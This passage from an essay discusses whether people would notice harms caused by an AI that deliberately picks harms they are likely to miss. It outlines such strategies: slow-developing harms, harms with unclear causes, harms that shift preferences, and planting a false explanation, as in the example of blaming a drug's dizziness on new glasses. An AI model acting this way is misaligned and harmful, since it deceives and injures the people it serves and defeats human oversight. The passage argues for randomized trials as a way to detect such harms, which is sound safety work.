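None of these studies involved an AI that tried to hide a harm. The flattering chatbots followed simple instructions to agree with people, and the AI in METR's trial was trying to help. The studies therefore can't show how often people would notice a harm that a capable AI chose because it expected them to miss it.

People would probably notice harm less often if the AI causing it could predict what they would notice. Suppose an AI has 100 ways to get what it wants at a person's expense, and the person would notice 95 of them. An AI that chose at random would escape notice 5 percent of the time. One that could predict what the person would notice would always choose from the other five. Based on the evidence from psychology, it might look for harms that develop slowly, have unclear causes or change what the person wants.

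The AI could also let the person feel the harm but give them a false explanation for it. If a drug was going to make a patient dizzy, the AI could mention beforehand that new glasses often cause dizziness. The patient would then report the dizziness accurately but blame the glasses. A doctor might catch the mistake, unless the AI was also better than the doctor at explaining dizziness.

People would be more likely to find such a harm with the researchers' method. If researchers randomly assign people to use an AI or go without it, a difference between the two groups can reveal a harm that nobody in either group has noticed. As with other results, this works only if people keep control of the measurements. It also requires a group willing to go without the AI, and METR was already struggling to recruit one at $50 an hour.
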